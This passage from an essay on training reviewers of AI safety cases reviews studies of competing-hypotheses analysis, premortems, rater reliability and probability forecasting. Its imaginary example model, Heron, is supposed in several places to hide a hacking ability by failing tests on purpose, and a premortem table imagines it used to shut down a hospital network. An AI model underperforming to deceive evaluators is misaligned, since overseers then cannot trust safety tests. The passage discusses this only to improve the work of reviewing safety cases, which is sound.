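In a 2017 review of twelve structured techniques, however, Stephen Coulthart judged ACH effective and the evidence for it highly credible. Mandel and colleagues reply that the early studies were small, often lacked a proper control group and rarely measured accuracy.

Defenders of ACH can object that the tribes problem was artificial, because real analysts do not receive a complete list of hypotheses and an exact percentage for every piece of evidence. Mandel and colleagues answer that a technique that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. That is plausible but not certain. A table may be most useful when there is too much evidence to remember, and this problem had only 12 percentages. The problem also gave the analysts all four hypotheses, so the trial provides no evidence about whether ACH helps people generate hypotheses,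 which is its first step and, for a reviewer, means anticipating threats.

Karvetski and Mandel tried to answer the objection with a more realistic task. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, none of them recruited as analysts, to decide whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence was vague, as it often is in intelligence work. A background check might indicate that a suspect was "likely" to be a street artist, while an informant of unknown reliability said the opposite. Participants first stated the probability they attached to each such phrase. The researchers could then use Bayes' theorem to calculate what each person's own numbers implied about each case.

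On most measures ACH made no difference. With or without it, participants gave answers that were much too close to 50%. The probabilities implied by their own numbers were on average 33 percentage points away from 50%, but their answers, once the researchers had corrected them to add up to 100%, were only 13 points away. Participants also saw each case twice, with the two sides swapped, and ACH users were slightly less consistent between the two versions. Their answers differed by 22 points on average, against 18 for the others, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. However, participants learned ACH from a single slide and from instructions along the way, so a defender of ACH could fairly say that they were hardly trained in it.

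Small samples are a more serious problem for the trial with British analysts. Its 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean error runs from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it, so a small benefit or a considerable harm is possible, but a large benefit is unlikely. The researchers also admit that both groups ranked the tribes so poorly that there was little skill for a technique to raise or lower, which limited what the trial could detect.

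The best argument for ACH may be that it lets others check an analyst's reasoning, whether or not it improves accuracy. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommended the technique for controversial issues on which analysts want to leave an "audit trail" showing what they considered and how they reached their judgment. A manager can ask why a rating in the table is −2, and safety cases exist to allow much the same scrutiny.

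A record is useful for this purpose only if it describes the reasoning that led to the conclusion, and in the British trial it often did not. Nine of the 25 trained analysts reached final conclusions that did not match their own revised tables, while all 16 untrained analysts whose notes allowed a comparison reached conclusions that agreed with their working. Only one trained analyst applied the rating scale consistently across the evidence, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whom Dhami and colleagues could assess. But Dhami and colleagues could discover the mismatches only because the analysts had written their reasoning down. An organisation would catch such errors if it checked the tables, but merely filing them would give it something close to "paper safety".

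### How well raters agree about the quality of a report

Checking a written record requires somebody who can tell good reasoning from bad. After their failures over Iraq, American intelligence agencies adopted written tradecraft standards for their reports. Among other things, analysts must explain how uncertain they are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. Supervisors can use the standards to grade a report long before anyone knows whether it was right.

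In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues tested how reliable such grades are. Fifteen raters used a scoring guide based on the standards to grade 64 reports about made-up intelligence problems. Although the raters had received training and had practised together, a single rater's grades had poor reliability. Grades averaged across a group of raters were much more reliable, and *Better Together* recommends using at least three raters.

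A standard formula shows why a few extra raters make such a difference. Let r be the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of the variation in grades that reflects real differences between reports. The reliability of the average of k raters is then

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.4, for example, reliability is 0.67 with three raters, 0.77 with five and 0.91 with fifteen. The formula assumes that the raters work independently and that their errors are unrelated. Three reviewers who discuss a safety case before grading it may agree more closely but provide less information.

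Reliable grades can still be wrong, because fifteen graders might all prefer a clear, well-organised report whose conclusion is false. The standards measure how well a report presents its reasoning. In the tribes experiment, the trained analysts listed more of the evidence and checked their assumptions more often than the untrained ones, so they might have earned better grades for answers that were no more accurate. Anyone who evaluates a course for reviewers by having experts grade their written reviews will have the same problem.

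### Correcting and averaging people's probabilities

Averaging also helped with the British analysts' probabilities. Mandel and colleagues improved these after the fact, without teaching anyone anything, in two stages.

They first corrected each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100%, changing them as little as possible. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%. Subtracting five points from each gives the closest set that adds up to 100%, which is 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The correction cut the mean error across all 50 analysts by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15, and removed nearly all of the difference between the trained and untrained groups. Dividing each probability by the total, which anyone can do on a calculator, reduced the error slightly further, to 0.13.

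Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts then reduced the error to 0.09. Correction and averaging together removed 61% of the original error. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first few analysts, and each analyst added after the third brought no significant further gain. Giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities were closer to adding up did not help.

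The researchers warn against reading the 61% reduction in error as the wisdom of crowds, because they put random numbers through the same process and found that averaging reduced the error by a similar amount. Random answers are not biased towards any tribe, so correcting them and averaging a large number of them gives 25% for each. This lowers the error from 0.33 for the raw random numbers to about 0.14, a cut of nearly 60% without any knowledge of the tribes.

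The analysts did know something, though. Their pooled error of 0.09 is lower than the 0.14 that random answers can reach. Averaging more analysts' answers also steadily improved the order in which they ranked the tribes, while averaging more random answers did not. Most of the 61% appears to have come from removing wild and impossible answers, and a smaller part from combining what the analysts knew. These results come from one problem with one right answer, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

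Organisations that review safety cases could easily have three reviewers each write down a probability before they confer, check that their figures for mutually exclusive outcomes add up correctly, and average them. Averaging would not remove a blind spot that all three share, and it requires reviewers to give numbers instead of verbal grades.

A third kind of correction requires a track record. In earlier work on real intelligence forecasts, Mandel and Alan Barnes found that analysts were underconfident: events they called likely happened more often than they said. Moving their probabilities further from 50% removed much of the bias. The correction worked because the researchers could compare the forecasts with what had happened. The same correction would make overconfident reviewers' judgments worse, and without outcomes nobody can know whether reviewers are overconfident or underconfident.

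### Teaching analysts to use Bayes' theorem

Brief instruction in Bayesian reasoning did improve analysts' judgments in an experiment Mandel published in 2015. The analysts learned to replace percentages with a natural sampling tree, which is a branching diagram of whole numbers.

The tribes problem shows how the method works. If the region had 400 inhabitants, the population shares would make 20 of them Acanda, 80 Bango, 120 Conda and 180 Dengo. Applying the percentage of Zimban speakers in each tribe gives 15 Acanda, 20 Bango, 90 Conda and 45 Dengo, or 170 speakers in all. Since 90 of the 170 are Conda, a person who speaks Zimban has a 53% chance of being Conda. The base rates are built into the first set of branches, so the analyst can't forget them. The final probabilities must add up to 100%, because every speaker belongs to one of the four tribes.

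Mandel gave analysts problems with two possible answers. They stated a probability for each answer and then chose one. Before the instruction, only 53% of them chose the answer they had called more likely in all eight problems. After it, 83% did. Their probabilities for the two answers had added up to less than 100% before the instruction, and the total came closer to 100% afterward.

This is a large gain for a short lesson, and it contrasts with the result of half a day of ACH, probably because the tree is a correct method for the problem and the ACH scoring rule is not. But the test came straight after the lesson and used the same kind of problem, so it is evidence of better judgment on a practised task, not of transfer or a lasting gain. Making choices agree with one's own stated probabilities is also a modest achievement, since a person can be consistent and still wrong.

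A reviewer would also lack some of the numbers, whereas the analysts were given every number in their problems. Nobody knows what proportion of models like Heron can carry out the two hard stages of an attack, or how often a capable model would fail on purpose to hide the ability. A reviewer could still draw the tree with guesses and vary them to see which ones change the verdict. If the verdict depends on how often a capable model would fail on purpose, the reviewer can ask the company for evidence about that next.

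## Premortem experiments

The British analysts in the ACH trial received all four hypotheses ready-made, but a reviewer has to think of what might go wrong. In a premortem, an exercise for doing this, people assume that a plan has already failed and write down why. It takes about an hour and requires no special knowledge, so a trainer could easily add it to a course for reviewers. Researchers have tested it several times, but they have mostly measured how many problems people list or how far their confidence falls, neither of which shows that people judge risks more accurately.

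### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein described the exercise in a 2003 book and a 2007 article. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem* summarises the book and Collins, in *The premortem*, summarises the article. Combined, their steps are:

1. The team studies the plan.
2. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has failed completely and embarrassingly. The ball doesn't show why.
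3. Everyone spends about three minutes alone, writing down every reason they can think of, including reasons they would normally leave out from politeness.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager. They keep going round until nobody has any left, and someone records them all.
5. The team deals with the two or three most worrying reasons and arranges another meeting about the rest.
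6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list to see whether any of the problems are starting to appear.

There are two explanations of why this might work. The first is that people who look for flaws in a plan usually still assume it will succeed, which limits what they look for. Someone who is told to treat the failure as certain and explain it can't answer that everything looks fine.

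The second explanation is social. A team is usually most harmonious at the start of a project, as McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* points out, so anyone who raises a problem can seem disloyal. In a premortem the leader has asked for problems, so naming one is a way of cooperating. Klein demonstrated the difficulty of speaking up in a class that McDermott (2023) attended. He let the participants read the agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events.

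Klein's examples fit the second explanation better. In one, a team was writing software for people who plan air campaigns. During the premortem, a previously silent member said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem, but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem worked because somebody in the room knew the answer. A premortem would have done less for the Nimrod's safety case, where the people who signed had not read the reports.

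If the first explanation is right, a premortem should help a reviewer who works alone. If the second is right, it should mostly help the developer's own staff, who risk offending colleagues when they criticise. Outside reviewers already have permission to criticise, although QinetiQ made little use of it.

### The 30% claim

In his 2007 article, Klein wrote that imagining that an event has already happened increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He attributed this finding to a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington.

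Collins compared this sentence with the experiment and found that it overstates the result. The effect came from certainty. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so the experiment doesn't support the word "correctly".

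Suppose a reviewer lists ten reasons why a safety case might be wrong, and five of them are sound. If a premortem adds three more reasons and all three are unfounded, the list grows by 30%, to 13, but the share of sound reasons drops from 50% to 38%. This could easily happen, since about half of the threats reported by the larger group of STRIDE students were false.

### Better reasons, or only more of them

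The experiment that came closest to measuring threat anticipation compared the premortem with ordinary brainstorming. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the two methods. All the teams received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. They had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

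A panel of senior academics then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as a "quality risk" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check whether a team had named the rare and potentially catastrophic risks that the project had missed. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more quality risks, proposed better changes and were better at naming the missed risks. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the study, reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests.

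This is the most encouraging result for reviewers, because the participants were professionals, the judging was blind and part of the answer key came from real events. But the study was small and covered a single plan. The 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes only about 20 teams, or roughly ten per method. The main measure also counted good risks without subtracting bad ones. And the requirement that risks be creative would have excluded some of the most important ones, such as familiar hazards that nobody has dealt with, like the Nimrod's H73 fire hazard.

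Researchers at Michigan Technological University tested whether premortems improve what people do as well as what they write. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 army cadets (52 in a later account) worked in small teams on six unfamiliar challenges on an outdoor course. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made fewer errors and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer overall.

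These are gains in actual performance, which almost no other premortem study measured. But the experiment compared the premortem with the cadets' normal routine, so any new exercise that made them stop and look for problems might have worked equally well. Two further experiments at the same university compared the premortem with an exercise in which people imagine the worst case. Among 72 people who evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. Among 82 people who evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons, so a team that has time might do better to use both.

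Practitioners' reports are favourable but provide weaker evidence. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, published by EFCOG, an association of contractors at American government energy sites, reports that premortems "greatly enhanced" project teams' ability to identify risks at the Savannah River nuclear site. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of those risks the teams would have found without premortems.

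### Lower confidence

Other experiments measured how confident people were that a plan would succeed. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic and divided them among five conditions. Collins reports that the premortem lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or listing cons alone. The comparison with cons alone is useful because those students were also looking only for faults. The researchers concluded that being certain of failure and concentrating on the reasons for it both made a difference. Klein invented the premortem, though, so a result from an independent team would be more convincing.

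The students then suggested solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group. This recovery is sensible if someone will carry out the solutions. But a reviewer who thinks of a fix for each problem may feel similarly reassured even if the developer makes none of them.

A smaller experiment gave similar results. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott asked 53 students to evaluate a university's plan to give everybody five days to change their password after a possible security breach. The premortem group imagined that the plan had failed completely, another group imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a third did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in either of the others. If the three conditions had the same effect, differences this large would arise about 2% of the time.

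Keysor and colleagues also compared students who did a premortem alone with students who did one in a group (43 in total), and found no significant difference in confidence. This fits the first explanation of why premortems work, since a student working alone has nobody to offend. But the experiment was a weak test of the second explanation, because students discussing a password policy have little to fear from speaking up. A better test would need employees discussing a plan that their manager liked.

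The largest of these studies uncovered a side effect. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in all:

| What people predicted | Participants |
|---|---|
| Their success at predicting the NBA basketball playoffs | 937 |
| Their results in fantasy football | 708 |
| Their progress towards a health goal | 615 |
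| How many of 20 anagrams they would solve (pilot) | 85 |

Some participants did a premortem, in which they imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did a premortem gave more reasons outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and fewer that involved their own skill or effort. They were no more likely to try to improve their results, for example by researching the question or changing their prediction.

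A reviewer who imagines that an approved system has caused a disaster could make the same kind of excuse. "The developer hid the test results" is a more comfortable explanation than "I never opened the test results". The Nimrod disaster involved both kinds of failure. The effect may be weaker in reviewers, because they mostly judge somebody else's system, while the participants in these studies were predicting their own success. A trainer could ask reviewers for at least one reason that is their own fault, though Gandhi and colleagues did not test that remedy.

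### When lower confidence improves a judgment

McKinsey Quarterly states that premortems reduce "overconfidence" more than other methods do. The student experiments measured only confidence in a single plan for an imaginary lockdown, so there is no success rate to compare that confidence with.

The Brier score shows why the distinction matters. If a reviewer gives the same probability p to a group of cases, and a proportion q of them turn out to be sound, the average score is

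(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term depends only on the cases, so the reviewer can improve the score only by bringing p closer to q. Suppose 70% of the cases are sound and a premortem makes two reviewers each lower their probabilities by 15 percentage points.

| Reviewer | Before the premortem | Brier score | After the premortem | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, overconfident | 90% sound | 0.25 | 75% sound | 0.21 |
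| Eli, underconfident | 60% sound | 0.22 | 45% sound | 0.27 |

Dana's judgment improves and Eli's gets worse. A cut of 15 points helps only people who were more than 7.5 points too high, so it can make even an overconfident person less accurate. Nobody knows whether reviewers of AI safety cases resemble Dana or Eli. Project leaders tend to be overconfident about their own plans, but the intelligence analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes studied were underconfident. A team that sets out to show that a system is unsafe, as Barrett's did, may also be sceptical enough already.

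If a premortem lowered a reviewer's confidence in every case equally, it would also leave discrimination unchanged, because the reviewer would still rank the cases in the same order. It would improve discrimination if reviewers thought of reasons for failure more easily for flawed cases than for sound ones, and so lost more confidence in the flawed ones. That is plausible, but testing it would require giving people both kinds of plan, and Veinott, Gallop and Keysor each used only one plan.

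A premortem could also lower confidence in a plan whether or not the plan is flawed. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who explain an imagined event come to think it more likely, which is called the explanation bias. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients. Some then explained why a patient might later have committed suicide, or given money to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still judged it more likely than others did. A premortem asks people to explain an imagined failure, so it could make failure seem more likely without adding any evidence.

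Defenders of the premortem can fairly reply that reviewers don't start out neutral. A safety case is a long explanation of why nothing will go wrong, and anyone who has just read one may already be biased towards believing it. Explaining a failure could correct that bias. This resembles an older remedy called considering the opposite, in which people who have explained one outcome then explain the contrary one. Hirt and Markman cite several experiments in which it reduced overconfidence and other errors.

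In their own experiments, people who explained two different outcomes gave less biased judgments even when the second was not the opposite of the first, apparently because they went on to consider further possibilities by themselves. The effect depended on whether the alternative seemed plausible. A reviewer might therefore explain a disaster, then a year without incident, and then a year of minor failures that the safeguards caught, before estimating any probability. This would probably distort the estimate less than stopping after the disaster.

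### How many reasons to ask for

Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, found that people who listed 12 reasons they might fail were more confident than people who listed 3. They asked 227 psychology students about their first exam, either 28 days before it, a few minutes before it or just after they had received their grades. Some students first listed 3 or 12 things that might lead them to do well or badly.

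Four weeks before the exam, students who listed nothing rated their chance of success at 8.2 on an 11-point scale, and those who listed three ways to fail rated it at 6.9. A few minutes before the exam, students who listed nothing averaged 7.0, but those who had to list twelve ways to fail averaged 8.0. Sanna and Schwarz attribute this higher confidence to people noticing how hard it is to think of examples. A student who struggles to find a tenth way to fail concludes that failure must be unlikely.

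This reasoning could be sound if the difficulty came from the quality of the plan. In the experiment, it came from the number the researchers asked for, which is not evidence about the exam. On this evidence, a trainer who demanded a dozen defeaters from every reviewer might make them more comfortable with a bad case. Klein's version avoids this problem by letting people stop when they run out of ideas.

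Unlike most premortem studies, this one also compared some predictions with what happened. Four weeks before the exam, students who had listed no ways to fail were much too optimistic about their studying. They predicted an average of 4.4 days on a measure that combined how early they would finish with how long they would spend, while classmates asked just before the exam reported 0.3. Students who had listed three ways to fail predicted 1.1 days, which was much closer.

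However, dividing 227 students among five listing conditions and three dates leaves only about 15 in each group. In *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate the finding that students become less overconfident and plan more realistically after listing reasons they might do poorly. They advised caution about the original conclusions until others had tried to replicate them. Their conference abstract gives no sample size, so the failure does not disprove the effect, but the evidence is too weak to design a course around either the benefit of a short list or the harm of a long one.

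A related method has slightly better evidence of accuracy. *Backward planning* describes four experiments in which people planned a task by starting from its completion and working back through the steps. They predicted longer completion times than people who planned in other ways, and in the fourth experiment, where the researchers could check the predictions, theirs were less biased. Like a premortem, this method starts from an imagined end point, but it does not assume failure. It also concerns how long one's own work will take, which is very different from how likely someone else's system is to cause harm.

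### A premortem on Heron's safety case

The safety case for Heron, the imaginary coding model, shows what reviewers could gain. Three reviewers have read it. Their leader announces that it is eleven months into the twelve that the case covers, and someone with no technical training has used Heron to shut down a hospital's network. After writing alone for three minutes, they read out these reasons:

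| Why it happened | What the reviewers can do next | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Heron could carry out the two hard stages of the attack and hid the ability | Ask for tests designed to draw out hidden abilities | Whether Heron could have hidden the ability from those tests too |
| The attacker used Heron for three stages and another program for the other two | Search for programs that carry out those two stages | How many unskilled people could combine them |
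| The hospital had an old machine that let the attacker skip a hard stage | Ask hospital security staff and compare the simulated networks with real ones | How common such machines are |
| The company updated Heron in the fourth month and nobody repeated the tests | Read the company's rules on retesting | Whether staff will follow the rules when they are busy |
| The reviewers read a summary of the hired attackers' report, but not the report | Read the report | Whether the attackers left anything out |

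The second reason is the most valuable. The company argued that an unskilled person would need Heron for all five stages, and it tested only what Heron could do. More tests of Heron would not have revealed that the missing stages might come from somewhere else. If the reviewers find a suitable program, a premise of the safety case is false. The third reason challenges the claim that an attack needs all five stages. The fifth reason is the kind that Gandhi and colleagues' participants tended to leave out, so the leader might have to ask for it.

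The exercise cannot establish that any of the five reasons is true. Suppose the leader put the chance of such an attack at 2% before the exercise and 10% after. Nobody examined new evidence during the hour, and the explanation bias alone could account for the rise. The reviewers would do better to follow up the reasons before stating their probabilities.

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems on national strategy, warn that participants can water down or delay a plan in a futile effort to remove all risk. Heron's reviewers would make this mistake if they refused to approve the case until the company had ruled out every reason on the list. Klein's instruction to start with the two or three most worrying reasons helps if the team chooses them well.

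Miller and Rosenblum also worry about leaks, so they hold their premortems within a trusted group and keep no written record. That may encourage people to speak freely, but it works badly for a safety review. Without a written list of the reasons, a decision-maker could not check whether anybody had searched for the other program, and nobody could later compare what the reviewers feared with what went wrong. The reviewers could record the reasons without the names of the people who gave them.

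## Forecasters trained in probability

Most premortem studies measured people's confidence without comparing it with what happened. Between 2011 and 2015, the American government funded a forecasting tournament that made this comparison by scoring the probabilities that thousands of people gave for real events. Researchers randomly assigned some of them to take a short course in probability first. The trained forecasters were more accurate in all four years.

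### The tournament and the course

IARPA, a research agency that the American intelligence services created partly in response to their mistakes about Iraq, sponsored a forecasting tournament. Five university teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree through professional societies, alumni associations, blogs and word of mouth. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, in which 199 questions closed. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and forecasters could revise their answers throughout.

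In the first year, 1,593 people stated probabilities directly, while others traded in a prediction market. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,593 to one of two courses or to none. They also assigned them to work alone, alone but with a view of other people's forecasts, or in a team. Each course took about 45 minutes and included questions to check understanding. The probability course taught people to:

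- start from a comparison class, meaning how often similar events have happened before,
- average several estimates, for example from polls, models and expert panels,
- extrapolate the trend when a quantity changes gradually,
- watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates.

One question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly in the last four months of 2011. The project's best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the share of earlier four-month periods with such a clash. They lowered the figure as the weeks passed without one.

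The other course, on scenarios, taught people to imagine more possible futures, question their assumptions and make sure their probabilities did not add up to more than 100%. It resembled the training that intelligence services already gave their analysts.

### The gain in each year

The project's researchers later published results for all four years. These are the average Brier scores of people who worked alone:

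| Year | No course | Course | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 (152 people) | 0.38 (119 people) | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The tournament added the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice those in the example of Ada, Bram and Chen. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.50. The largest gain, from 0.39 to 0.34, is about the same as going from always giving the right answer a 56% chance to always giving it 59%. This is a modest improvement, but the training took less than an hour per person.

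The first row is for the probability course. People who took the scenario course also averaged 0.38, but when Mellers and colleagues included people in teams, they found the probability course slightly better. The project merged the two courses in the second year and added a module on politics in the third.

These figures include only people who answered more than 30 questions. The first-year groups averaged 177 people at the start, and more of the untrained people than the trained ones met this requirement. If the course put off people who were not very committed, the figures would overstate its benefit. But Mellers and colleagues kept nearly everyone in their own analysis of that year and still found a clear benefit.

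The benefit lasted through forecasting seasons of eight to ten months, on questions nobody had practised. This is better evidence of a lasting gain than any of the experiments on ACH, premortems or security courses provides. However, forecasters could reread the course at any time, and the new questions were of the same general kind as the old ones. The tournament therefore shows that the skill lasts with some support, but it provides little evidence about whether the skill transfers to a very different task, such as judging a written argument.

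It is less clear which part of the course helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts based on comparison classes had a better average score, 0.17 against 0.42 for all the forecasts with a ticked box. But nobody assigned the principles at random, so people may have used comparison classes mainly on easier questions. The forecasts that drew on the politics module were no more accurate.

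Some of the gain may also have come from trained people putting in more effort. In the first year, they made 1.58 forecasts per question, compared with 1.35 for untrained people. People who revised more often were more accurate. Mellers and colleagues found that the course still helped after they adjusted for the number and timing of forecasts.

### Calibration or discrimination

To check whether the course had only made overconfident people more cautious, Mellers and colleagues divided the Brier score into three parts:

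Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred. Resolution, a measure of discrimination, is high when events that a forecaster calls likely happen much more often than those the forecaster calls unlikely. Variability depends only on the questions.

Ada, Bram and Chen each judged 100 practice cases, of which 30 were flawed, so variability was 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for all three. Ada had no calibration error and no resolution, so she scored 0.21. Bram also had no calibration error, but his resolution of 0.06 lowered his score to 0.15. Chen had the same resolution as Bram and a calibration error of about 0.05, so she scored 0.20.

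The course improved both calibration and resolution. The evidence is stronger for resolution. In either year, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. For calibration, the figure was just under one in twenty. The trained forecasters were therefore better at telling events apart, not just more cautious.

Training reduced overconfidence but did not remove it. Forecasters were least reliable when they claimed to be certain. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of a question's open period were right only about 70% of the time.

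### Teaching people or choosing them

After the first year, the project took the 60 best forecasters, five from each experimental condition, and put them into five teams of twelve. It called them superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues compared them with everybody else in the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Average Brier score | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
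|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no course | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, course | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no course | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, course | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, the course reduced the error of people working alone by 8%. Working in a team without the course reduced it by 18%, and the superforecasters' error was about half that of untrained people working alone. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* puts the overall advantage of teams at about 10%. The course helped people in teams less, and only in the middle weeks, not in the first or last. Colleagues who criticise each other's reasoning may already provide some of what the course teaches.

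*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) describes choosing the best performers each year as the winning strategy. If the top performers' first-year success had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but they did not.

That supports the claim that choosing people matters more than teaching them, but the superforecasters also had excellent teammates and a flattering title, and they made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Some of their advantage must have come from this extra work. To measure the effect of selection alone, the project would have had to leave some of its best forecasters, chosen at random, in their old groups.

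Differences between ordinary participants also support selection less than the superforecasters' scores suggest. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy among 743 participants, but so did training and teamwork. In the project's four-year analysis, training predicted accuracy better than cognitive ability did, and all the measured factors together explained only 10–20% of the variation in accuracy. After the first year, there was no sign that people of higher or lower ability benefited more from the course.

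Selection is also harder for an organisation that reviews safety cases. The project could pick the top 2% because it had scored a very large number of people on dozens of questions each. An organisation with 50 potential reviewers has one person in the top 2% and can't identify that person without a similar record of scores, but it can train all 50 immediately.

Statistical pooling doesn't require training the forecasters, and its simplest form doesn't require their track records either. The Good Judgment Project's best algorithm gave more weight to some forecasters than to others and discounted old forecasts. It then moved the average further from 50%, because people who each know only part of the evidence tend to be cautious, and averaging their forecasts doesn't correct for that. In a later tournament on risks to humanity, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, simply taking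 the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's course improved accuracy by only about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, measured against the spread among its forecasters. This comparison is rough because the tournaments had different questions and participants, but it agrees with the improvement from pooling the British analysts' judgments.

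### Why forecasters could learn

Mellers and colleagues compared their forecasters with meteorologists predicting rain, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, all of whom are well calibrated. These people make the same kind of judgment many times and soon find out whether they were right. The project's forecasters answered an average of 48 questions in the first year and 65 in the second, and a website showed them their scores.

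Feedback alone may not be enough. Among people who had never taken the course, those returning for a second year scored 0.39, the same as newcomers, so they had apparently learned little from a year of scores that they could carry over. Returning forecasters who had taken the course scored 0.34. The tournament can't show how much feedback contributed to that result, because every forecaster received it.

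Calibration is hard to judge from a small sample, so a reviewer needs to answer many questions. Suppose a reviewer claims 90% confidence in each of ten judgments and gets seven right. A perfectly calibrated person would do that badly about 7% of the time, so the result could be bad luck. If the reviewer gets 35 right out of 50, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation, because a calibrated person would do that badly less than 0.01% of the time.

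Reviewers get almost no feedback of this kind on claims about catastrophic risk from AI. Suppose one reviewer puts the chance of disaster from each new model at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Even if the first is right, there is about a 61% chance that 50 models will be released without a disaster. Until a disaster happens, the more worried reviewer will have a slightly worse Brier score, but the difference will be no more than 0.0002 per model, even on the tournament's larger scale.

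When a rare event happens, good judgment can look bad. The best forecasters had thought the clash unlikely, but on 11 December 2011 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. This hardly mattered across 199 questions, but a reviewer of safety cases might see only one such event in a career.

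Reviewers also learn less from rejecting a model than from approving one. If a company releases a model they approved, reviewers may eventually hear about a failure. If the company withholds a model they rejected, nobody finds out whether the model would have been safe, so overly suspicious reviewers can keep raising false alarms without seeing any evidence that they are wrong. Practice cases with known answers would correct both false alarms and missed dangers.

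### Writing out the whole distribution

A trainer who can't provide feedback might try to reduce overconfidence with a belief distribution. In this exercise, a person divides the possible outcomes into ranges and gives each a probability, with a total of 100%. A reviewer might do this for the score that Heron, the imaginary coding model, will reach on a hacking test a year from now. The exercise seems sensible because it makes the reviewer consider outcomes they would not otherwise think of, and earlier research had found that it reduced overconfidence.

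In the earlier experiments, some participants stated a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer, while others filled in a distribution, from which the researchers calculated a 90% range. The calculated ranges were wider and contained the answer more often. Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, argued that this comparison was flawed because people facing a row of sliders may put a few per cent on each simply because the form seems to expect it, even for outcomes they consider impossible. That would widen the range without making anyone less confident.

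Hu and Simmons therefore measured confidence the same way for everyone. In one of their ten preregistered studies, 583 American football fans guessed how many points a team would score in an upcoming game. Some then gave probabilities for eight ranges of scores, some gave a 90% range, and some did neither. Afterwards, they all rated their confidence, estimated the chance that their guess was within five points of the result, and decided whether to bet a small bonus on it.

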